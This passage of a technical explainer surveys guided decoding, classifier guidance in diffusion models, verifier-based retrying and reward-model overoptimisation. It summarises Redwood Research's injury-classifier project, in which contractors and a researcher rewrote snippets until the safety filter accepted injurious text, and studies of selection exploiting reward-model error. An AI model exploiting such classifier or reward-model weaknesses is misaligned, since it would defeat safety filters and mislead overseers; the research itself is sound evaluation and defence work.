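| GPT-2, unsteered | 52% | 25 | 0.85 |
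| PPLM | 52% | 33 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 22% | 60 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 13% | 32 | 0.84 |

An automatic classifier scored toxicity, and such classifiers overrate toxicity in some dialects. But human raters agreed with it on the main result. When they compared DExperts with each of the other three, they more often judged DExperts less toxic.

### Scoring an unfinished output

A discriminator trained only on finished outputs may have learned nothing useful about partial ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained on complete answers may give partial answers arbitrary scores, because the training comparisons constrain only how complete answers score against each other. It is therefore realistic that a discriminator can't tell two partial outputs apart.

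Reward models score some partial answers less reliably than others. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that, on 50 prompts, the correlation between a reward model's scores for partial and complete answers rises steadily as the partial answer gets longer. The paper takes this as evidence that partial scores are reliable. But some of the rise is automatic, because a longer partial answer contains more of the complete one, and the correlation is lowest early in the answer, when each choice constrains the most text. The score also depends on where the answer is cut off. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that a reward model can give the better of two partial answers a lower score merely because it ends mid-word.

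Predicting far ahead is even harder. In *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation*, Spangher, Hua and colleagues (2023) steered whole news articles so that each sentence played an assigned role, such as main event or background. Their discriminator identified the current sentence's role with an F1 score of 0.65 (1 would be perfect), and its performance dropped rapidly for sentences further away.

Training on prefixes is the natural remedy, but it requires deciding what a prefix's score should mean. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines it as the probability that the final answer will be correct, which is the quantity in Bayes' rule. The training signal is noisy because it comes from sampled continuations. With eight continuations of a prefix whose true success rate is 50%, the estimate is typically off by about 18 percentage points. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided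 Text Generation* (2025) instead scores a prefix by the best complete answer that could follow it. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, no prefix then scores higher than one that leads to the best answer. But A and B can both lead to a good ending, so both would get the top score and A would stay at 50%. This score is better suited to searching for one excellent output than to sampling from the conditional distribution.

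Prefix training doesn't guarantee good steering either. In *Director*, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) tested dialogue systems on toxic prompts and used a separate classifier to judge whether the replies were safe. The unsteered model scored 61%, FUDGE 63%, and ranking finished replies 75%. Their version of FUDGE could only reorder the ten likeliest tokens at each step, whereas Yang and Klein had considered 200. FUDGE helped more on a second task, avoiding self-contradiction, where it scored 88% against the unsteered model's 77%.

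Arora and colleagues' own design gives the generator a second output layer, a classifier that scores every candidate token in one pass. It reached 90% on safety and took 0.32 seconds per reply, compared with 1.99 seconds for FUDGE. Much of the safety gain came from training the generator and the classifier together. When the researchers froze the generator, the safety score fell to 78%, only slightly better than ranking.

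### Following the gradient in images and diffusion models

The gradient can be used more directly with images. Liu, Kothari and Alahi (2019), in *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks*, used a GAN's discriminator to repair the generator's samples. The generator produces an image, the discriminator's gradient adjusts the activations in one of the generator's layers, and the later layers turn the adjusted activations into a new image. The loop repeats until the discriminator's score passes a threshold or the loop reaches its step limit.

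Refinement can reach images that the generator would never have produced, which filtering cannot do, but the discriminator is least reliable on those images. Even an ideal discriminator's output depends only on the ratio of real to generated images, which can be high where both are extremely rare. If a type of image makes up one in 100,000 real photographs and one in ten million generated ones, the ratio is 100 and the discriminator outputs 0.99. Refinement moves samples towards regions where this ratio is high, and it may stop at a poor image that the discriminator classifies as real. Liu, Kothari and Alahi address this by alternating between refining samples and retraining the discriminator on the refined ones. On a toy problem with eight clusters of unequal size, their full method, which ends with a rejection step, recovered all eight and clearly outperformed the earlier methods that only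 accept or reject samples.

Diffusion models give the gradient a more regular role. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image, or a numerical representation of a text, remains. It does this by estimating the direction in which the current noisy state z would become more probable. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule turns its product into a sum, so steering towards a class y only adds a term:

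$$\nabla_z \log p(z \mid y) = \nabla_z \log p(z) + s\,\nabla_z \log p(y \mid z)$$

The first term comes from the diffusion model and the second from a classifier, which gives classifier guidance its name. The equation is exact when the strength s is 1. *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* (Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) explains that people often set s above 1, which targets a modified distribution proportional to p(z)p(y | z)^s.

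Even with a perfect diffusion model and a perfect classifier, a guidance strength above 1 leads away from the intended distribution, much as it does in text. Suppose a noisy state has an even chance of becoming a cat. Its class probability is 0.5, and a strength of 2 squares that to 0.25. The intended distribution instead depends on the average of the squared class probabilities of the finished images. Those probabilities are all 1 or 0, so squaring doesn't change them and the average stays at 0.5. Guidance therefore avoids undecided states more than the intended distribution requires, and some kinds of cat may pass through more undecided states than others.

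The classifier also has to judge outputs that are still noisy. One can train it on noisy examples or, as Lovelace and colleagues do, use the diffusion model to estimate the clean output and classify that estimate. The estimate is an average of all the clean outputs the noisy state could become. If the state could become a cat facing left or a cat facing right, the estimate is a blur of the two, unlike any photograph in the classifier's training data. One correction Lovelace and colleagues describe is to classify points scattered around the estimate, with a wide scatter early in the process.

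Diffusion can correct a small early error in later steps, while a language model that writes token by token can't take back a token. Lovelace and colleagues use this by having a diffusion model draft the gist of a continuation as a list of 768 numbers. A linear classifier guides the draft, and an ordinary language model turns it into text. They report better control than earlier steering methods on several datasets.

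### The cost of pushing harder

A gradient can raise the discriminator's score without producing the attribute. Dathathri and colleagues warned that, without their restraints, PPLM quickly generates "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples". Even with the restraints, steering for sentiment lowered human ratings of fluency from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5, although perplexity barely changed, from 42.1 to 41.8. When Liu, Sap and colleagues used PPLM to steer GPT-2 towards positive text, average perplexity rose from 29 to 142, which they attribute to occasional outputs that had broken down completely.

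*The Illusion of Control* (2026) reports a more extreme failure with classifier inversion, which works backwards from a classifier to an internal representation that should carry the wanted attributes. None of 20 outputs was a fluent review. Nine were jumbles or loops of repeated words, and eleven were grammatical but off the subject, such as city news, with no sign of the attributes. The benchmark's own classifier tends to assign default labels to text this degraded, which makes its accuracy figures hard to trust, so the researchers added a language-model judge. The sample is too small to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that the method wasn't working.

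Repetition can make perplexity misleading in the same way. Yang and Klein tried a baseline that adds a fixed bonus to topic words without looking ahead, and it often just repeated those words. Its score for distinct word pairs was 0.42, compared with 0.78 for the unsteered generator, and human raters gave it 2.50 for fluency, compared with 4.21 for FUDGE. Yet its perplexity was slightly better than the unsteered generator's, because repeated words are easy to predict. Steering doesn't always reduce variety, however. On the couplets, FUDGE raised the score for distinct word pairs from 0.74 to 0.79, perhaps because the strict form forced it to use less common words.

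Liu, Sap and colleagues varied the steering strength and found that fluency declined smoothly as control of sentiment increased. At the setting they chose, the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts rose from 50% to 94%, and perplexity rose from 29 to 46. For prompts that the unsteered model had continued negatively 25 times out of 25, the same setting produced positive text only 36% of the time. As in a story that has already opened with B, the discriminator can only choose among endings to which the generator assigns low probability.

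### Guided decoding in 2025 and 2026

Methods derived from these early systems are still in use. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists guided decoding as one of three main families of recent methods for choosing tokens, and places DExperts in another, contrastive decoding. Newer contrastive methods often need no specially trained experts. Some contrast a model's predictions under two opposed prompts, and others contrast its predictions with and without a source document. Researchers also still steer models by changing their hidden states, often by adding fixed "steering vectors", which avoids PPLM's need to compute new gradients at every token.

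Much recent guided decoding uses reward models rather than classifiers for sentiment or topic, and it often scores larger units than tokens. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes systems in which a search uses a reward model's scores to choose which reasoning steps to keep. The main complaint about systems that still work token by token is the amount of computation they need, and some newer reward models score all candidate tokens in one pass, as GeDi did. The approach has also spread beyond prose. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender that generates an item's code one symbol at a time, while a small scoring layer attached to the frozen generator guides the search.

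Step-by-step steering can miss the intended distribution over complete outputs, a problem that *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses with sequential Monte Carlo. This method develops many partial outputs in parallel, weights them by reward, and regularly replaces low-weight outputs with copies of high-weight ones. In the two-token example, about 50 of 100 partial stories would start with A and 50 with B. If the discriminator again can't tell the openings apart, the generator continues all of them normally, and about 45 of the A stories and 5 of the B stories end well. Copying from those 50 restores the correct 90% share for A, because the method discards the bad B stories instead of forcing good endings onto them.

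A second version of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' method uses lookahead to make its intermediate distributions match the intended one exactly. They report gains on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, of up to 54.9% over the base model and 9.1% to 15.3% over the strongest alternative sampling methods. However, running many outputs in parallel uses up part of the computation that steering was meant to save, and if the early scores aren't useful, every output can still lack a rare property. If one story in 10,000 rhymes and the discriminator can detect a rhyme only at the end, then 99% of the time none of 100 parallel stories will rhyme.

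## How reliable can a pass-or-fail filter be?

Redwood's injury classifier is a good test of how low a filter can push the share of bad outputs when wrong rejections cost little.

### A filter that rejects anything doubtful

Ziegler and colleagues defined an injury as anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. The generator was a 2.7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on fan fiction, and the classifier had 304 million parameters.

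The classifier was trained on 166,210 snippets labelled by contractors, each made up of a three-sentence excerpt and one continuation. Injuries are rare in ordinary fan fiction, so the team picked excerpts likely to lead to one, which raised the share of injurious snippets to 10%.

The team then chose the threshold based on how filtering affected the quality of the stories. Raters compared pairs of continuations, and the team used their choices to estimate how often people would prefer a filtered continuation to an unfiltered one at each threshold. They took the lowest threshold at which they were confident this figure stayed above 48%, where 50% means that filtering makes no difference to quality. At that threshold, the system rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious.

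The test set contained 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. The classifier accepted 2 of those and rejected 25.5% of the harmless ones. When raters compared filtered and unfiltered continuations of 5,000 excerpts, they preferred the filtered one 49.3% of the time, with ties counted as half.

By these counts, the filter accepts 2 injurious snippets and about 72,700 harmless ones, or 2.8 failures per 100,000 accepted outputs. Without the filter, about 2,400 per 100,000 would be failures. Ziegler and colleagues estimate 3.0 per 100,000 with the filter because they gave more weight to excerpts that need many draws, since the real system keeps drawing until each excerpt has a continuation.

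Those excerpts also explain why the system rejected 50–60% of the sentences the generator proposed, although the classifier rejects only about a quarter of harmless snippets. Suppose the classifier accepts 80% of continuations for nine excerpts and 10% for a tenth. If the generator makes one attempt at each, the classifier rejects 27% on average. But if the generator retries each excerpt until a continuation is accepted, the tenth needs about ten attempts and the other nine need about eleven in total, so 53% of all attempts fail.

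An estimate based on two misses is very uncertain. Ziegler and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0 to 7 per 100,000 and warn that it is probably too narrow. A standard calculation for a count of two, ignoring the weights, gives 0.3 to 10. The labels are also imperfect at this level of precision. The first two labellers disagreed about 391 of the test snippets. Because of a miscommunication, they also had no "Unsure" option, which the team had counted as injurious in training. One of the final classifier's misses was "You didn't look so good last time I saw you", which might refer to an injury, an illness or a hangover.

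Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to the strict threshold, and they say it is unknown whether other tasks would tolerate one. A story can continue in many ways, so plenty of good sentences remain after the classifier rejects a quarter of the harmless ones, but if a question has only one right answer, rejecting it leaves nothing correct to return. Even for stories, the losses were uneven. For some excerpts that already described blood or death, the classifier rejected all 100 continuations and the system returned nothing. Raters also judge one sentence at a time, so their preferences can't show whether a kind of harmless scene has disappeared from the stories.

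### What adversarial training changed

A low average failure rate doesn't show how the filter will perform against someone trying to fool it. Redwood Research estimated that finding one failure by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 outputs and cost about $10,000. Contractors with a rewriting tool found one every 13 minutes, for about $8. Most of that advantage came from searching deliberately, since contractors without the tool still found one every 20 minutes.

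The project's main aim was to use adversarial training to make such failures harder to find. Adversarial training means finding inputs that the classifier gets wrong and adding them to its training data. The team did this in three rounds. Contractors first wrote failures by hand, then a language model paraphrased them, and finally contractors used the tool to rewrite injurious snippets until the classifier accepted them. In each round, the new examples replaced an equal number of ordinary ones in the training set.

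| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious test snippets accepted | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated failures per 100,000 accepted outputs | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Harmless test snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Finding a failure took about twice as long after the training. There was no measurable change on ordinary stories, because the difference between 3.0 and 2.2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

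Failures are still easy to find even when the search takes twice as long. The contractors mostly found borderline cases, where the text only implied an injury. But one of the researchers, using the same tool, took about an hour to find a sentence that the filter accepted even though a character clearly dies in it.

Redwood Research later added a note to its announcement that the tone had been "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". The team had hoped for a system in which nobody could find an injurious output, and concluded that it had fallen well short. It suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks, which would make it look more robust without making it better at detecting injuries. The team didn't take the result as evidence that adversarial training can't work, since it had retrained the classifier only a few times and mostly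 on borderline examples.

### The ceiling on retrying

Before the injury filter was applied, 97.6% of the generator's sentences were harmless. If 97.6% had contained injuries instead, the same error rates would have left injuries in about 4% of the accepted sentences, roughly 1,500 times the actual share. This is a problem for a popular use of filters, in which a weak generator produces answers until a verifier accepts one.

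Suppose each try is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. By the filtering formula, the answer that eventually passes is correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, this is 0.2/0.28, or 71%. Retrying raises the generator's accuracy from 20% to 71%, and spending more computation on retries does not raise it further.

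*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact result for a limited number of tries, N. A single try passes with probability s = p + (1 − p)f, so at least one of N tries passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Multiplying that by the ceiling gives the chance of ending with a correct answer. The table applies this to the same example.

| Tries allowed | Correct, if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer | Correct, with f = 0.1 | Wrong answer accepted | No answer |
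|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| 2 | 36% | 34% | 14% | 52% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 28% | 4% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% | 29% | 0% |

For the first few tries, the imperfect verifier does almost as well as a perfect one. A short trial can therefore make retrying look much more promising than it is.

Rejecting correct answers also lowers the ceiling, because wrong answers then make up a larger share of those that pass. If the verifier rejects 30% of correct answers, the ceiling falls from 71% to 64%. If it never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting correct ones only adds time. To raise the ceiling from 71% to 95% without improving the generator, f (the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers) would have to fall from 10% to 1.3%.

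### Problems the generator cannot solve

The formula applies to one problem at a time. If the generator can never solve a problem, then p = 0 and every accepted answer is wrong. With f = 0.1, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is 10% after one try, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty. For these problems the best result is no answer, and each retry makes that less likely.

Putting a generator's average accuracy into the formula can therefore give a ceiling that is much too high. Suppose the generator solves half of the problems 40% of the time and the other half never. Its average accuracy is 20%, for which the formula gives a ceiling of 71%, but with unlimited tries only 43% of its final answers are correct. Among accepted answers, 71% are correct after one try and 61% after up to five. Going from five tries to unlimited tries adds correct answers on 2% of the problems and wrong ones on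 30%.

Real generators have this kind of uneven ability. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, succeeds in an average of 27% of its attempts on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. Given its measured solve rates, it would solve only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the problems.

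An answer that passes only after many failures therefore deserves less trust. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), Rao, Yu and colleagues grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts it took to get a solution past an automatic verifier, and human experts then checked a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts rejected 28% of solutions to problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models used as judges also found more errors in the groups that needed more attempts, but they missed many, reporting error rates of 24% and 13% for the five-to-eight group.

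### Weak programmers and incomplete tests

Code is a natural place to look for this ceiling, because tests are easy to run and often incomplete. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the few unit tests that come with each problem as the verifier, and counted a program as correct if it passed a much larger test suite that other researchers had written for the same problem. They sampled at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

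Models that were weaker on single attempts had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. For some models, this share was so large that even with unlimited retries they could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. One wrongly accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded decimals down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

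Iyengar confirmed on three sets of programming problems that tests accept a larger fraction of wrong programs from stronger models, perhaps because those programs are closer to being right. But stronger models write far fewer wrong programs, so their accepted programs can still be more reliable. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and the tests accept 30% of its wrong programs, 7% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and the tests accept only 10% of its wrong programs, 29% of its accepted programs are wrong.

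Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many tries a model should get. They scored each accepted correct program as 1, subtracted a penalty for each accepted wrong one, and scored no answer as 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even when computation was free. With a large enough penalty, the best limit was zero. The best limit varied a lot between models, and for some of the weaker ones it was much higher when the penalty was small.

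A simple model in the same paper explains the low limits. In the model, 58% of the problems are easy for Llama 3.1 8B, with an 87% chance of success per try, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first try, 84% of accepted programs are correct. That try finishes most of the easy problems, so the share falls to 58% on the second try and 42% on the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third try is harmful on balance. If it does four times as much harm, the second try is too, and above about five times even the first isn't worthwhile.

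### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Mathematics verifiers often check only the final answer, so they pass solutions that reach it by invalid steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check the steps as well. They tested general Llama models and mathematics-focused Qwen models on three benchmarks, including AIME, a demanding American school competition. A solution with the right answer failed the human check if it skipped essential steps, used faulty logic, contained a significant miscalculation or misunderstood a concept.

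Sampling more solutions raised accuracy under both the automatic and the human check, but the gap between them remained. This was true whether a reward model chose among complete solutions or guided the search step by step. The strongest Qwen model reached a larger share of its right answers through faulty reasoning as the benchmarks got harder. On AIME, Llama models had this problem more often than Qwen models, and even a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

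The results also cast doubt on coverage, or pass@N, a common measure of what retrying could achieve. Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer, so with a large N it gives credit for a single lucky guess. Wang and colleagues found that coverage was well above best-of-n accuracy when only the answers counted, but that the gap shrank considerably when the reasoning also had to be valid. Much of the apparent room for improvement from a better verifier came from solutions with invalid reasoning, which such a verifier should reject.

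These findings depend on a strict standard that counts a solution as flawed if it omits its working, even if the model could have supplied it. The human checks covered at most 100 problems per benchmark. Wang and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length before answering, which have since become standard, so the size of the gap may be quite different in current models.

### Faults in the tests

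Test suites can fail correct work and pass incorrect work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checks of a test suite for coding agents that rebuild old software. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

Those numbers don't show that wrong acceptances are rare. People have a reason to investigate a failed test but usually don't notice a faulty program that passes, so an audit that starts from surprising failures will mostly find wrong rejections.

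Adding tests can catch more errors, but passing them all doesn't prove that an answer is correct. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a run of 20 mathematics problems in which a verifier checked answers at a sample of points. The verifier passed three wrong answers, each time because the sample didn't include the case that would have exposed the error. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, 100 random tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time.

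Taking a majority vote over several checks of the same answer removes some random error, but it can also lower the ceiling, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time, and the judge accepts each correct answer 95% of the time. A fifth of the wrong answers are convincing and pass 70% of the time, and the rest never pass. With one check per answer, the ceiling is 63%. With very many votes, every correct answer and every convincing wrong one passes, and the ceiling falls to 56%. Iyengar proves that extra votes lower the ceiling whenever they multiply wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Real language-model judges met this condition on a set of 500 MATH problems, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

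### When retrying pays

Retrying works best with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. Proof checkers, which are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, come closest. Retrying can then reach 100% accuracy on any theorem the generator has some chance of proving, and wrong rejections only mean more attempts. But the formal statement must match the problem people had in mind, and Wang and colleagues note that translating ordinary mathematics into formal language remains difficult.

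With other verifiers, retrying helps when wrong acceptances are rare compared with the generator's chance of solving the problem. A system can also limit the number of tries and return nothing if none passes. Iyengar shows that, after N tries, wrong acceptances reduce the chance of a correct answer by at most N times the fraction of wrong answers the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, they reduce it by at most one percentage point over ten tries, compared with a verifier that accepts none.

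Replacing the answers a verifier flags can make results worse even when most of its warnings are right, because a retry may fix a wrong answer but may also spoil a correct one. Suppose a verifier flags 100 answers, of which 80 are wrong. If retries fix 10% of the wrong answers and spoil 60% of the correct ones, the system gains 8 correct answers and loses 12.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports almost no gain from replacing flagged answers. Replacing all of them added 8 correct answers on a test of 1,319 questions. A rule that used further evidence to choose between the old and new answers added 15, raising accuracy from 27.8% to 29.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The generator was weak, so many of its retries were wrong too.

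The best policy therefore depends on the generator, the verifier and the mix of problems. Iyengar's method measures all three on a small set of labelled examples, then chooses how many samples to draw, which models to use and how much checking to do. Across several benchmarks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The labels have to come from a more reliable source than the verifier, because the verifier's own verdicts don't show which of its acceptances were wrong.

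## Why does stronger selection eventually make outputs worse?

Retrying with an imperfect verifier eventually stops helping, and ranking by score can make outputs worse. As n grows, best-of-n usually improves the outputs at first, but beyond some point their true quality can fall while the proxy score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

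### Choosing an output partly for its error

An output's score is U = V + X, where V is its true quality and X is the discriminator's error. Picking the output with the highest score favours a large X as well as a large V.

Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average quality of outputs with score u:

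$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, half of the score is error, so outputs that score 4 have an average quality of 2. Average quality still rises with the score, so this kind of error makes selection less effective but never harmful.

That conclusion depends on the error being light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly, as in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they are much more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold falls back to the generator's average without selection as the threshold rises. Very high scores are far more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality, and because the error is unrelated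 to quality, outputs with huge errors are typically of ordinary quality.

The table compares two hypothetical discriminators. The first makes normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation as quality. The second scores 999 outputs in 1,000 perfectly and makes an enormous error on the remaining one. These errors vary so much in size that the output with the largest one always wins. The table gives quality in standard deviations above the generator's average.

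| Outputs sampled (n) | Quality of the pick, normal error | Quality of the pick, rare enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 2.60 | 0.02 |

The second discriminator is better up to n = 100 but useless at n = 5,000. Ordinary testing could miss the problem, since a random sample of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing none of the enormous errors.

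A KL penalty doesn't reliably help with heavy-tailed error. Suppose one output in a million has ordinary quality but a score of 10,000, and the rest score about 0. Giving that output 1% of the probability raises the average score by 100 but adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence. Even a penalty weight of τ = 100 would subtract only about 8.

In the reward models that researchers have checked, the error seems to be light-tailed, so the theorem is more a warning than an explanation of the declines seen in experiments. The theorem also makes the optimistic assumption that error is independent of quality. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that the aim was to show that bad outcomes are possible even under this assumption. If the outputs that the discriminator overrates most are also worse than average, selection can push quality below its starting point.

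### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing the whole curve with human raters would take an enormous number of judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by picking the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They used a small model's score to select answers or to train the model that wrote them, and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

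With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, they fitted the gain in gold score with two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

RL stands for reinforcement learning. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly overoptimisation then reduces it.

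For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. By the usual formula for best-of-n, n is then about 148.

| n | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, best-of-60,000 is about as good as best-of-4 but requires 15,000 times as many samples. The decline is slow because d grows slowly with n. Quality would return to its starting level only at d = 4, or about 24 million samples.

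Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so with a = 1 and b = 0.5 it is at d = 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

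Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier. It didn't give higher quality at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

Better reward models did help. Larger ones had a smaller b, and training them on more comparisons generally gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Quality peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

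Independent, light-tailed error can't explain these curves, because it never makes quality fall. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the decline to the reward model's errors on outputs unlike its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They didn't test this explanation directly.

The experiment can't detect any way in which the gold model itself differs from what people want. Gao and colleagues also note that reward models' scores are substantially correlated. If a small model and the gold model overrate the same answer, the experiment records no error.

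Overoptimisation can also happen without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three methods that train the generator directly on human comparisons, including Direct Preference Optimization. They trained generators with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against human ones. With all three methods, summary quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many of the runs with weaker limits on divergence did best after only a quarter of the training data. The largest generator was less affected, and with one of the methods its summaries hardly got worse.

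The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a best-of-n formula fitted them about equally well. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for either formula. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline, so long answers weren't the only cause.

### How much selection the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate stronger selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much stronger in a simplified model. The possible outputs have independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of them are relevant to any given prompt. If the system has M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, its average gain in true quality is at most

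$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The two terms are separate limits. A generator that has moved by K nats can't gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information. The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM are relevant, and give no information about the rest. The system can do no better than find the best of those 2pM, and the average quality of the best of m normal draws grows only like √(2 ln m).

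Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence adds risk and no benefit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a divergence budget that grows with ln(pM).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the logarithm is 8.7 nats and the gain is at most 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit to only 4.7σ. They would also add 2.3 nats to the budget, enough for best-of-n to use about ten times as many samples.

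The theory is much more useful for describing this growth than for choosing n. The paper also proves that a well-designed system can achieve gains of the same general form, but with ln(p√(2M)) in place of the larger logarithm. In the example, the smaller logarithm is 2.0 nats and the larger is 8.7. Best-of-n reaches 2.0 nats at about 20 samples and 8.7 at about 16,000.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest true quality that best-of-n reached with any n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence against fast growth than for √(ln M) specifically. The advantage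 of √(ln M) was clearer for the larger reward models.

These tests concern the height of the peak, and the theory doesn't explain the fall after it. The score in its proofs is the exact average quality of each output given the comparisons. Maximising such a score can't make outputs worse on average, but real reward models don't have that guarantee.

### Selecting more cautiously

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on best-of-n without assuming any particular distribution of errors. If the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs is ε², its mean squared error on the selected outputs can be up to nε², because best-of-n can make any output up to n times as likely. The resulting loss in quality can be as large as about √(nε²).

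Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the reward model is exactly right except on one output in 400, which is worthless but gets the top score. The mean squared error, ε², is then 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05. The chance of returning a worthless output is 1% with best-of-4, 22% with best-of-100, and 63% with best-of-400.

Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss does grow in proportion to √n, up to logarithmic factors. There is also a loss because a small sample may contain no good output, and this loss shrinks as n grows. The best n balances the two losses, but it depends on the prompt and on errors the system can't observe.

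Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It multiplies each output's original probability by a weight that grows in a straight line with its score r(y):

$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

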